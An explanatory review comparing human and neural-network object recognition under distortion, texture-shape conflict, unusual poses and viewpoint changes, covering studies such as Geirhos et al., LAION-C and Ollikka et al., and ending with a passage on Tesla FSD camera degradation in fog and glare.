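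Geirhos and colleagues removed the shortcut by repainting every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 classified images by shape 81% of the time. Although it had trained on none of the distortions, it also became more accurate on all of them except blur, where it did worse than before.

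Training on the repainted pictures alone reduced accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture and then on ImageNet alone brought it to 76.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the network's new robustness to its use of shape, since rain or speckle spoils a texture more easily than an outline. But repainting also gave the network much more varied pictures. In 2021 Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues tested these two explanations separately and found that the variety of styles accounted for the gain in robustness, and that the preference for shape was only a by-product.

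Later networks came closer to people on the texture test. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that a very large vision transformer classified images by shape rather than texture 87% of the time.

### Larger training sets in 2021

The Tübingen group repeated and extended its comparison in 2021. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues collected 85,120 answers from 90 people and tested 52 networks, using 17 sets of images. Twelve sets had distortions like those used in 2018, and the other five contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, repainted photographs and the images with conflicting shapes and textures.

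The training method in itself made little difference. Eight networks that had learned without labels were about as robust as ordinary networks trained with labels. The size of the training set mattered much more. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million pictures. In their review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) report that networks trained on at least 14 million pictures came close to human accuracy overall, and two exceeded it. The most accurate, Noisy Student, had used 300 million.

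None of the networks did nearly as well as people on blurred images. This fits the earlier finding about texture, because blur removes fine detail and leaves the coarse shape.

### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different images. The 2018 experiments couldn't test for this properly because each person had seen different images. In 2021 several people saw exactly the same ones, so the researchers could calculate error consistency, which measures whether two observers err on the same images more often than their accuracies alone predict:

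```
κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

Two observers agree here when both are right or both are wrong about an image. Suppose a person gets 90 of 100 images right and a network gets 80. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the expected agreement is 0.74. If they actually agree on 0.80 of the images, κ is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23.

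| | Expected number of images | Observed number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 75 |
| Only the person right | 18 | 15 |
| Only the network right | 8 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 5 |

Most of the 80% agreement comes from images that both observers find easy. κ is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images. Two observers with different accuracies can't reach 1. In this example, κ would be only about 0.62 even if the network failed on every image that the person got wrong. κ also ignores which wrong answers they gave, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that calls it a bottle count as agreeing.

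Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2021 that people's errors matched other people's more closely than any network's did. Of the 52 networks, CLIP made errors most like people's. Noisy Student had the highest accuracy but the eighth-lowest error consistency with people. Most networks tended to fail on the same images as one another, even when trained by very different methods. Larger training sets often brought a network's errors closer to people's, though not on every set of images.

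### Children and visual experience

In a 2023 study, Lukas Huber, Robert Geirhos and Felix Wichmann tested whether people, like networks, need to see a great many images to become robust. They had 146 children aged 4 to 15 sort distorted images. Children aged four to six were already more robust than networks trained on ImageNet. Like adults, the children relied on shape rather than texture. Huber and colleagues also estimated how many images the children had seen in their lives, and concluded that the children had needed little data compared with networks of similar robustness.

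The size of the difference depends on what counts as an image. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day and moves their eyes three times a second will have looked at something about 240 million times by age five. A network that goes through ImageNet's training pictures 90 times, a common length of training, processes about 115 million images, counting repeats. CLIP's training went through 400 million pictures 32 times, for a total of nearly 13 billion. If each look counts as one image, this rough estimate gives the child more images than an ordinary ImageNet network but far fewer than CLIP. Most of the child's looks are at the same few rooms and people, so the number of different scenes is much smaller than 240 million.

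Unlike the networks, children also watch objects move and turn, pick them up, and start life with a visual system shaped by evolution. The study makes it unlikely that people are robust merely because they have seen many distorted images, but it can't show which of these other advantages matters most.

### How ImageNet-C wore out

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019, is the most widely used test of distorted images. It has no human participants and applies 15 distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's test photographs. The distortions include several kinds of noise and blur, artificial snow, frost and fog, and digital damage such as the blocky patterns that heavy JPEG compression leaves. The overall score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so 100 means the network did as badly as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50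 scored 76.7, and one trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs scored 69.3.

A test on distorted images measures how well a network handles unfamiliar images only if its training set contained nothing similar. Most ImageNet photographs are clean, but pictures on the web are often distorted. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the web pictures in LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found similar images. A network trained on such a collection may do well because it can generalise or because it was trained on similar distortions. Close matches in the training data couldn't explain most of CLIP's success on natural photographs, but that finding may not hold for artificial noise and blur.

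Eric Mintun and colleagues found in 2021 that some data augmentation methods improved networks' performance on ImageNet-C only because the altered training images resembled the benchmark's distortions.

### Six new distortions

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C as a replacement. They looked for distortions so artificial that even a huge collection of web pictures would contain very few like them, and chose six:

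- **Mosaic** divides the photograph into tiles and replaces each with part of another photograph of a similar average colour. The grid ranges from 4 by 4 to 28 by 28 tiles.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the photograph as columns of short, bent strokes.
- **Glitched** shifts rectangular regions sideways and moves the colours out of line with one another.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 by 14 grid.
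- **Geometric shapes** covers the photograph with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures, which hide between 62% and 93% of the object.
- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs, which hide between 66% and 92% of the object.

The researchers applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, producing more than 130,000 images. The weakest versions were nearly as easy to classify as the originals, while at the strongest, either people or an ordinary vision transformer could only guess.

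To check that the new images were unfamiliar, the researchers used a network to measure how far each test set was from LAION's pictures. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. They also noted that networks did much worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity, because a picture with nine-tenths of the object hidden would be hard no matter how often a network had trained on similar pictures.

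### People and networks on LAION-C

Nineteen students each sorted 600 images, giving 11,400 answers. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on a class. They first practised on other distortions so they wouldn't get used to the ones in the test. Each student saw two of the six distortions, so only about six people saw each one.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on the same kinds of image. The table gives average accuracy over the five distortion strengths. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

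| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 19.9% |

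The best network differs from row to row. The last row's network score is from one large vision transformer, EVA, while the best person's overall score averages the best scores of different people. Comparing the best of 58 networks with the best of only about six people favours the networks, so the small differences in the first three rows mean little. But EVA's lead of 20 points over the average person is too large to come from this selection. People still beat every network when the vertical lines are strongest.

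The general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a smaller sample, slightly above the average person's score. Newer models have since replaced both.

To test whether the low scores arose because the distortions had destroyed the information needed to recognise the objects, Li and colleagues further trained a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 other photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, and it reached about 90% or more on the other four. The images therefore contain enough information to sort most of them correctly.

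That information can come from the background. When stickers hide nearly all of a fish, the strips of water between them may still suggest a fish. Li and colleagues suspect that networks use such clues, and that this helps explain why they outperform people on hidden objects. EVA may also have done well because it had learned partly by filling in missing pieces of pictures. That can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2, a network with similar training, got 43.8% right on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes. The paper's detailed results for these two distortions don't match its averages, so the exact figures are uncertain.

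### What the scores can support

Error consistency between people and networks on LAION-C ranged from about 0 to 0.4, similar to the range for older networks in 2021. Li and colleagues infer that networks have become more accurate without becoming more like people. They also suggest that higher scores may now indicate vision that is less human.

Their experiment can't fully support this inference. Only one person saw each image, so the data can't show how consistent people's errors were with one another. Many answers to the hardest images must have been guesses, and two people who guess will also fail on different images. The 2021 study is better evidence of a difference between people and networks because it could compare people with each other.

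Short viewing time is a stronger objection to the earlier studies than to LAION-C. In the 2018 and 2021 studies, people had only a fifth of a second before the mask appeared. Participants in the LAION-C study had 2.5 seconds, long enough to move their eyes over the image several times. They might have recognised more with unlimited time, but a brief glimpse can't explain a 35-point difference on the checkerboard.

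A more serious limitation is that these distortions are artificial. Stickers resemble objects that stand in front of one another, and the checkerboard somewhat resembles patchy light, but a flat pattern can't reproduce the shading of a solid object. In tests by Rohan Taori and colleagues, robustness to artificial distortions only weakly predicted robustness to natural changes. A score of 98.6% on checkerboards is therefore poor evidence that a network could recognise a face lit from the side. The advantage of artificial images is that neither the people nor the networks are likely to have been trained on them.

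### New comparisons in 2026

Error consistency records which images an observer gets wrong but not which categories the observer confuses. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) studied these confusions in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, using the answers from 2018 and 2021. They treated each observer as a communication channel, with the true category as input and the answer as output, and measured how much information the answers carry.

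With 16 equally common categories, each answer from a perfect observer carries 4 bits of information. Suppose two observers are each right half the time. The first always confuses the same pairs, calling every missed cat a dog and every missed dog a cat. A "dog" answer then narrows the choice to two animals, so each answer still carries 3 bits. The second spreads its errors evenly over the other 15 categories, so each answer carries only about 1 bit.

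Caglar and colleagues used each observer's confusions to estimate how heavily it penalizes each possible error. They then calculated the least information needed to keep the average penalty below any given level. The result is what information theory calls a rate-distortion curve, where "distortion" means the penalty for errors, not damage to the image. The curve's slope shows how much extra information it takes to reduce the average penalty, and its curvature shows how abruptly that amount changes.

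Across 73 test conditions, CLIP's accuracy didn't differ significantly from people's, but its curve was steeper and more sharply bent. Most other families of network also had more sharply bent curves than people, but vision transformers' curves bent about as much as people's. Networks trained on many kinds of noise were more accurate than people, and their curves bent less.

Caglar and colleagues interpret a sharp bend as brittleness, meaning that an observer does well up to some level of damage and then suddenly fails. In their tests, networks with more sharply bent curves lost accuracy more abruptly as noise increased, but for other changes to the image the relationship was reversed. The curves show that people and networks organise their errors differently, but they don't yet reliably predict sudden failure.

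In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered to deceive a machine. Some earlier studies had found that this training also made networks more like human vision. The researchers used an image generator to search for pictures on which two such networks confidently disagreed, for example with one answering "lion" and the other "race car". They showed 1,008 of these pictures to 60 people, who chose between the two labels.

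Each of the four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, because each picture paired two networks that gave different answers, and each person had to choose one of those answers. A network with human-like categories could still have scored far above the others, but none did. People's choices were consistent with one another, as the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

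The researchers then tested 17 other networks that had the same kind of training but had not been used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks that were harder to fool agreed with people no more often. Because the researchers designed the pictures to expose disagreements, the pictures are even less like ordinary photographs than those in LAION-C. The results therefore don't show how often such networks would differ from people in daily use.

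Classifiers built from text-to-image generators may come closer to human judgements. Reznik and colleagues cite 2024 work by Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos, who found that such classifiers relied on shape about as much as people do, had nearly human accuracy on distorted images and made errors similar to people's. Nobody has yet established whether these classifiers would also agree with people on pictures designed to make the networks disagree with each other.

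## Objects in unusual poses

An unusual pose is an orientation in which people rarely see or photograph an object, such as a fire engine on its roof or a chair from below. Unlike blur, speckle or stickers, an unusual pose changes the object's outline and visible parts without damaging the photograph. ObjectNet contains many such poses, but it mixes them with unusual rooms and clutter. With computer-rendered objects, researchers can turn a single object and keep everything else the same.

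### What turning in depth does to an image

Suppose a point on an object lies a distance x to the right of the object's centre, y above it and z in front of it, towards the camera. If the camera is far away, the point appears in the photograph at (x, y), and the photograph doesn't record z. Three movements change the point's horizontal position in different ways:

```
shift by a distance a:                  new x = x + a
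turn by an angle t within the picture:  new x = x cos t − y sin t
turn by t about the vertical axis:      new x = x cos t + z sin t
```

The first two formulas use only x and y, so a program can shift or rotate a photograph without any information about what it shows. The third formula needs the depth of every point, which the program would have to infer.

When an upright book 16 cm wide and 3 cm thick turns until its spine faces the camera, its image changes unevenly.

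| Angle | Width of the cover in the picture | Width of the spine | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 16.0 cm | 0 | 16.0 cm |
| 30° | 13.9 cm | 1.5 cm | 15.4 cm |
| 60° | 8.0 cm | 2.6 cm | 10.6 cm |
| 90° | 0 | 3.0 cm | 3.0 cm |

As a book turns from face-on to edge-on, the first 30° hardly change its outline, but the last 30° remove more than two-thirds of its remaining width and hide the rest of the cover. A network that recognised the book by its cover would then be unable to identify it.

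### Traffic objects at random angles

For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus, a taxi and a traffic light. They tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on rendered images of these objects. To check that the images were realistic enough, they first rendered 36 ordinary views of each object. The network labelled 83% of these views correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet's test photographs.

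The researchers then placed each object at random angles, positions and distances in front of a plain background. For the median object, the network got only 3.09% of the images right. This figure reflects distance as well as rotation, because the network's correct answers came mostly from images where the object was close to the camera. The study had no human participants, and some of the objects may have been too small for anyone to recognise.

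A second experiment gives better evidence about rotation. The researchers started from poses the network classified correctly and changed one angle at a time. Turns of only 8° to 10° could cause an error. The network did far better on ball-like objects, whose outline hardly changes when they turn.

ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. But if ResNet-50 fails on nearly all random poses too, most of this agreement would arise by chance. The result for YOLOv3 is more informative. This object detector, which was trained on a different collection of photographs, failed on 75.5% of the same poses.

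Alcorn and colleagues tried training a network on difficult poses by adding misclassified images of their 30 objects to ImageNet's training set. This didn't help much with other objects from the same classes, so a network that had learned to recognise one school bus upside down could still fail on another.

### Which turns cause the most errors

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested rotation separately from position and distance. They centred each of 17 rendered objects in the image, kept it at a fixed distance, and turned it about one axis at a time in steps of 2°. Each object was shown against two suitable natural backgrounds and a plain grey one. An ordinary ResNet-50 easily recognised all the objects when they were within 10° of upright.

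Beyond that range, the 38 networks they tested lost an average of 29.5 percentage points of accuracy, with losses ranging from 14.5 points for the best network to 45.5 for the worst. The best was a large version of Noisy Student, which had also been the most accurate network on distorted images in 2021. Networks trained on larger collections generally did better, while the type of network and the training method made little difference.

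Noisy Student made some errors that a person might also make, such as confusing a hammerhead shark with another kind of shark when the head was out of view. But it also labelled a cannon rotated by 90° as a harp or a guillotine. It recognised a forklift in every orientation, though, so its tolerance of rotation depended heavily on the object.

Abbas and Deny compared three kinds of rotation: turning the object in depth, turning it within the picture while the background stayed upright, and rotating the whole picture. Turning in depth was slightly harder than turning within the picture for most networks, and accuracy was lowest at 90°. This is probably because of how the object's outline changes. A book's outline, for example, is least like the front view at 90°, but after a half-turn the book shows its back cover, whose outline is the mirror image of the front.

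Noisy Student's data augmentation had included rotation, and the network did very well when the whole picture was rotated. It did less well when the object was turned in depth or rotated against an upright background. Augmentation can't produce a turn in depth from a flat photograph, which lacks the necessary depth information, and rotating whole pictures doesn't train a network to recognize an upside-down car on an upright road. The best networks did better when the background rotated with the object, while weaker ones did better when the background stayed upright, apparently because they relied on it to identify the object.

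Combining changes made the task harder. Abbas and Deny turned objects about all three axes at once and also made them smaller. They could predict most networks' accuracy on the combined changes by multiplying the accuracy for each change alone. For example, a network that recognises 90% of small objects and 80% of turned ones would recognise about 72% of objects that are both. The best network got 75% right in this test. Ordinary scenes often combine several changes, so a network that is moderately weak on each can make many errors.

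The networks lost much less accuracy on real objects. Abbas and Deny used about 10,000 images from videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on average than for the same classes in ImageNetV2, though four networks trained on very large datasets did about equally well on both sets of images. But someone who walks around a bench seldom films its underside, so the videos contain fewer unusual poses than the rendered images.

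### People and networks on the same poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave the same images to people and machines. They rendered 51 kinds of object, such as a violin, a stretcher and a canoe, without a background. Each object appeared upright and in 180 random rotations. For each object, they used Noisy Student to choose one rotation that it recognised and one that it didn't. It recognised six of the objects in every rotation, so the final set had 147 images instead of 153.

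Each question offered two labels, the correct one and a wrong one that Noisy Student had chosen or come close to choosing, so guessing would be right half the time. For example, a question about a rotated stretcher offered "stretcher" and "matchstick".

The 24 participants each saw 49 of the images. Half of the participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. Each image was followed by a backward mask, half a second of flickering coloured squares. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer. Afterwards they saw the same images again without a mask or a limit on viewing time, and took two seconds on average.

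The researchers tested five image classifiers and seven vision-language models. They left out Noisy Student because it had chosen the images.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
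| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Rotation made no significant difference to people when they had unlimited time. The five classifiers were almost perfect on upright objects but lost more than 30 points on rotated ones. They also did well when the objects were within 10° of upright, so the artificial look of the images can't explain the drop.

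Among the vision-language models, the two Gemini models did about as well as people with unlimited time, while Claude 3 Opus scored below chance. This may be because answers that matched neither label counted as wrong.

Ollikka and colleagues contrast these results with the 2021 finding that large networks were closing the gap with people on distorted images. They point out that most of those distortions changed texture but not overall structure, and that people saw the images only briefly.

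### How much the choice of poses matters

The main weakness of the comparison is that the poses were selected using a network. Noisy Student had already misclassified almost half of the rotated images, and networks tend to make similar errors. The five classifiers got only 54.2% of those images right.

The five networks averaged 80.0% on the poses that Noisy Student had recognised. SWAG, the best overall, got 82% right, and people with unlimited time got nearly 100%. The gap between networks and people is therefore smaller than the main figures suggest, but it remains even without the images that Noisy Student had failed to recognise. This half of the test may even favour networks, since an image that one network recognises is more likely to be easy for another.

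Neither half of the test shows how networks would do on randomly chosen rotations. Ollikka and colleagues put Noisy Student's failure rate on random poses at about 14.5%. If Noisy Student's failures had made up that share of the test, the five classifiers would have averaged about 76% accuracy. This is only a rough estimate, because the failure rate comes from Abbas and Deny's different set of objects, and the wrong labels would still have come from Noisy Student. Those labels, such as "matchstick" for a stretcher, are often likely to mislead a network but not a person.

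With the background removed, nobody could identify the object from its surroundings, so any loss of accuracy came from the rotation. But the scores may not apply to ordinary scenes, where the background can help or mislead.

The two-choice questions may also have helped people more than the five classifiers. A person who didn't recognise an object at first could look again with both labels in mind, and perhaps a vision-language model could too. But the classifiers scored all 1,000 ImageNet labels in one pass, and the researchers compared two of those scores afterwards.

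Another possible explanation for Gemini's result is that its training data included images of the 3D models, which were available online. Google had published too little about the training for Ollikka and colleagues to check this. All seven vision-language models tested are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with the leading models of 2026.

### Why people need more time

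When people saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate as the five classifiers but made different errors. Most people still recognised the stretcher, while every classifier chose "matchstick", perhaps because the stretcher's thin legs resemble matches. People had more trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the classifiers got this right, possibly by using the pattern on the jellyfish's surface. This fits the earlier evidence that networks rely more on texture and people more on shape, although Ollikka and colleagues didn't vary texture and shape separately.

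Mayo and colleagues had also found that people need longer to recognise some photographs than others. This may be partly because the brain accumulates evidence. Its signals are noisy, and coarse and fine details reach the cortex at different times, so a longer look gives it more information. If random noise averages out, showing an image for nearly four times as long should roughly halve the noise. A viewer who is right 70% of the time after 40 milliseconds would then be right about 84% of the time after 150. People got 88.4% right, so accumulation alone could account for much of the improvement. This calculation assumes that all the poses are equally hard and that the mask stops the accumulation.

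Recurrent processing, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, could also explain the improvement. It begins after about 80 milliseconds, so a mask shown at 40 milliseconds may prevent it, but not one shown at 150. The returning signals seem to help people group features and fill in missing ones, which would be useful when an object hides some of its own parts. Recurrent processing may also be how the brain accumulates evidence, so the two explanations could both be correct.

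With more time still, people can move their eyes from one part of the object to another and combine what they see. This probably involves brain areas outside the visual system and starts at least 150 milliseconds after the first glance, so it can't explain why people did better at 150 milliseconds than at 40. It may have helped them reach 98.9% with unlimited time, but time wasn't the only difference in that condition. People had also seen the images once already, no mask followed, and both labels were on the screen from the start.

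Older experiments suggest that people may also turn objects in their minds. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of shapes made of cubes and asked whether they were the same shape in different orientations or mirror images. People took about a second longer to answer for every 60° of angle between the shapes. In 1985 Pierre Jolicoeur similarly found, as Abbas and Deny note, that people took longer to name drawings of everyday objects the further the objects were from upright.

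At the rate of mental rotation Shepard and Metzler measured, a quarter-turn would take 1.5 seconds. Nobody could complete one in the 150 milliseconds an image was shown, although people could have continued rotating it from memory after the mask. Jolicoeur also found that the delay shrank as people practised with the same drawings, so they may rotate an unfamiliar view at first and later recognise it directly.

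An ordinary image classifier does the same amount of computation for every image, however hard the pose. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that networks might benefit from recurrent processing, but they knew of no tests of recurrent networks on unusual poses.

### Judging how far an object has turned

Someone can recognise a mug by its handle without knowing how far the mug has turned. Shepard and Metzler's task requires reasoning about the rotation itself, because a shape and its mirror image have the same parts. A system could therefore be good at naming rotated objects but poor at this reasoning. Most rotation tests from 2026 measure the reasoning.

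In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 vision-language models with photographs of 73 products on a turntable. They showed the models two views of the same product and asked whether it had turned and by how much. They also asked for a particular view, such as the back, or for the view after a given turn. The table compares people with GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 overall.

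| Task | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 97.9% | 100% |
| Is the turn less than, equal to or more than 90°? | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Which picture shows a named view? | 75.9% | 100% |
| Which picture shows the object after a given turn? | 37.5% | 87.2% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time in the second and third tasks, so GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than chance at comparing a turn with 90°. People weren't good at choosing the exact angle either, but their wrong answers were usually close, such as 30° instead of 45°.

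The models' mistakes followed a different pattern. When asked for the exact angle, three open models that Wang and colleagues examined closely answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 91.8% of the time, and did much the same without pictures. They could tell whether an object had turned, but mostly seemed to default to familiar angles when asked how far.

These models contained some information about the angle. A simple classifier trained on their internal measurements told small, medium and large turns apart better than the models' own answers did. The researchers then built a small decoder that reads this information and passes it back to the model as text, which raised average accuracy across all eight of their tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points. The models therefore fail partly because they don't make full use of information they already have, although even the classifier had trouble recovering exact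 angles.

### Imagining the result of a turn

It is even harder to predict how something would look after being rotated. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Readable Yet Unpredictable* with short strings that still make sense after a half-turn, such as 16, which becomes 91. The rotation is within the picture, so no parts disappear.

The researchers tested nine fairly small open models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 99.4% of the strings correctly both before and after the turn, but when shown only the original, it predicted the turned version correctly 0.3% of the time. The best model was right 6.1% of the time. Models also had difficulty when given the string as text instead of a picture, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation.

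In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) gave larger models a task similar to Shepard and Metzler's. Each of 40 problems showed a stack of cubes and three alternatives, and the model had to find the one that no rotation of the stack could produce. GPT-5.2 got 50% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 37.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing and about 79% for people in an earlier study.

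The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 a program that could turn the objects and send back pictures. Accuracy over ten runs was only between 50% and 62.5%, so the difficulty was not just in imagining the turn. When the program could also reset the objects to a standard view, which made matching stacks look identical, accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5%. GPT-5.2 could compare aligned pictures but had trouble choosing the turns needed to align them.

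In a simpler test, GPT-5.2 saw pictures of an object before and after a 15° turn and named the right direction for only one turn out of six. Hayashi and Hirata also tried VGGT, a transformer trained to work out camera positions from pictures. It found the rotation between two views in 41 of 80 pairs, compared with 14 of 80 for the language model with the rotation program. This suggests that suitable training matters more than the general type of network, although VGGT also failed on many large turns.

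Other tests from 2026 show wide differences between models and between tasks. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) reports accuracies on mental rotation by 90° ranging from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) reports that both open and commercial models have particular trouble matching objects between different views of a scene. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), people did better than models on nine of 13 tasks. On one that required working out a complete 3D structure, people got 93.3% right and the best model 7.2%, but on another the best open model beat people by 26.7 points.

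### Recognising a place from another side

Moving the camera around a scene is similar to turning an object, but objects at different distances also change places in the picture. A tree to the left of a house may appear to its right from the other side. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a place after such a change of viewpoint. It adapts the Four Mountains Test, which doctors use to detect damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation.

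Each question shows a computer-generated landscape with four landmarks, then four possible matches. One shows the same place, and the other three have the landmarks in different positions. The colours and lighting always change, so matching pixels doesn't help. In 20 of the 100 questions the camera stays where it was, and in the other 80 it moves around the scene by 45° to 180°. Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right.

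| Observer | Same viewpoint | New viewpoint | New viewpoint, less similar wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 100% | 82% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 31% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 39% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90% | 19% | 25% |

The last column shows how much the results depend on the choice of wrong answers. To measure how much two places differ, a program rotates one layout to fit the other as closely as possible, then averages the remaining distances between matching landmarks. In the standard test, the closest wrong answer typically differed from the right one by 6.8 metres. When Frey replaced the wrong answers with places that differed by at least 31.4 metres in the typical question, Gemini 3.8 Flash did much better and GPT-5.6 Luna also improved. He concludes that these two models capture the layout, but only coarsely.

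The open models gained little from the wider spacing. As Qwen2.5-VL increased in size, its accuracy at recognising a place rose from 30% to 75% from the same viewpoint but fell from 29% to 20% from new viewpoints. One of these models stayed below chance even when told to rotate the scene mentally or imagine it from above. A version of Qwen3-VL that reasons at length before answering did no better from new viewpoints than the ordinary version.

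The 16 models together did worst when the camera moved by 135°, with 15% of answers right, and improved to 23% at 180°, so turning further did not always make the task harder. Frey suggests that the models may look for something like a mirror image of the original, which works better after a half-turn than at angles in between. With only 20 questions per angle, the results for any single model are imprecise.

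The human score comes from a single participant, so it shows that someone can solve most of the questions but not how well people usually do. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash were not their developers' strongest models by October 2026. Their difficulty with new viewpoints isn't evidence that they would fail to name an upside-down chair, since in 2024 Gemini 1.5 Flash already named rotated objects about as well as people did.

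## Deployed systems in poor light: driver assistance and eye screening

Researchers usually test networks on images in which people can recognise the object. A system in daily use also receives some images that are too poor for anyone to interpret, so it has to detect when an image is unreliable and either warn someone or decline to answer. Tesla's driver assistance and Google's eye screening both had trouble with this. US regulators suspect that Tesla's system failed to detect bad images, while Google's rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses gave it.

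### What glare and fog do to a camera image

A camera-based system can miss a car ahead because the sensor recorded too little of it, or because the recognition software misread the image. Better software can solve only the second problem.

Glare can erase the contrast between an object and its background because each pixel has a maximum value. Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 0.2, the road around it has a brightness of 0.4, and the maximum is 1. If scattered light from a low sun adds 0.9 to both, the values should be 1.1 and 1.3, but the sensor records both as 1 and the car can't be distinguished from the road. With half the exposure, the sensor would have recorded 0.55 and 0.65, and the car would still be visible.

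Fog blocks some of the light from an object and adds light of its own:

```
recorded brightness = object's brightness × t + fog's brightness × (1 − t)
```

Here *t* is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog. If half gets through 50 metres, a quarter gets through 100 metres and an eighth through 150. The table uses an assumed fog brightness of 0.8.

| Conditions | Car | Road | Difference |
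|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Fog, car 100 metres away | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.050 |
| Fog, car 150 metres away | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.025 |
| Clear air with strong glare | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

If random noise in the sensor changes each value by about 0.01, the car at 150 metres is faint but still detectable, so a network that misses it has made a recognition error. At 250 metres the difference would be only about 0.006, and noise could hide the car from any recogniser.

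### The investigation of Tesla's cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating this detection software on 17 October 2024, after four crashes. In one of them, a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Just Auto describes an engineering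 analysis as a required step before a recall, so the upgrade isn't a finding that the vehicles are defective.

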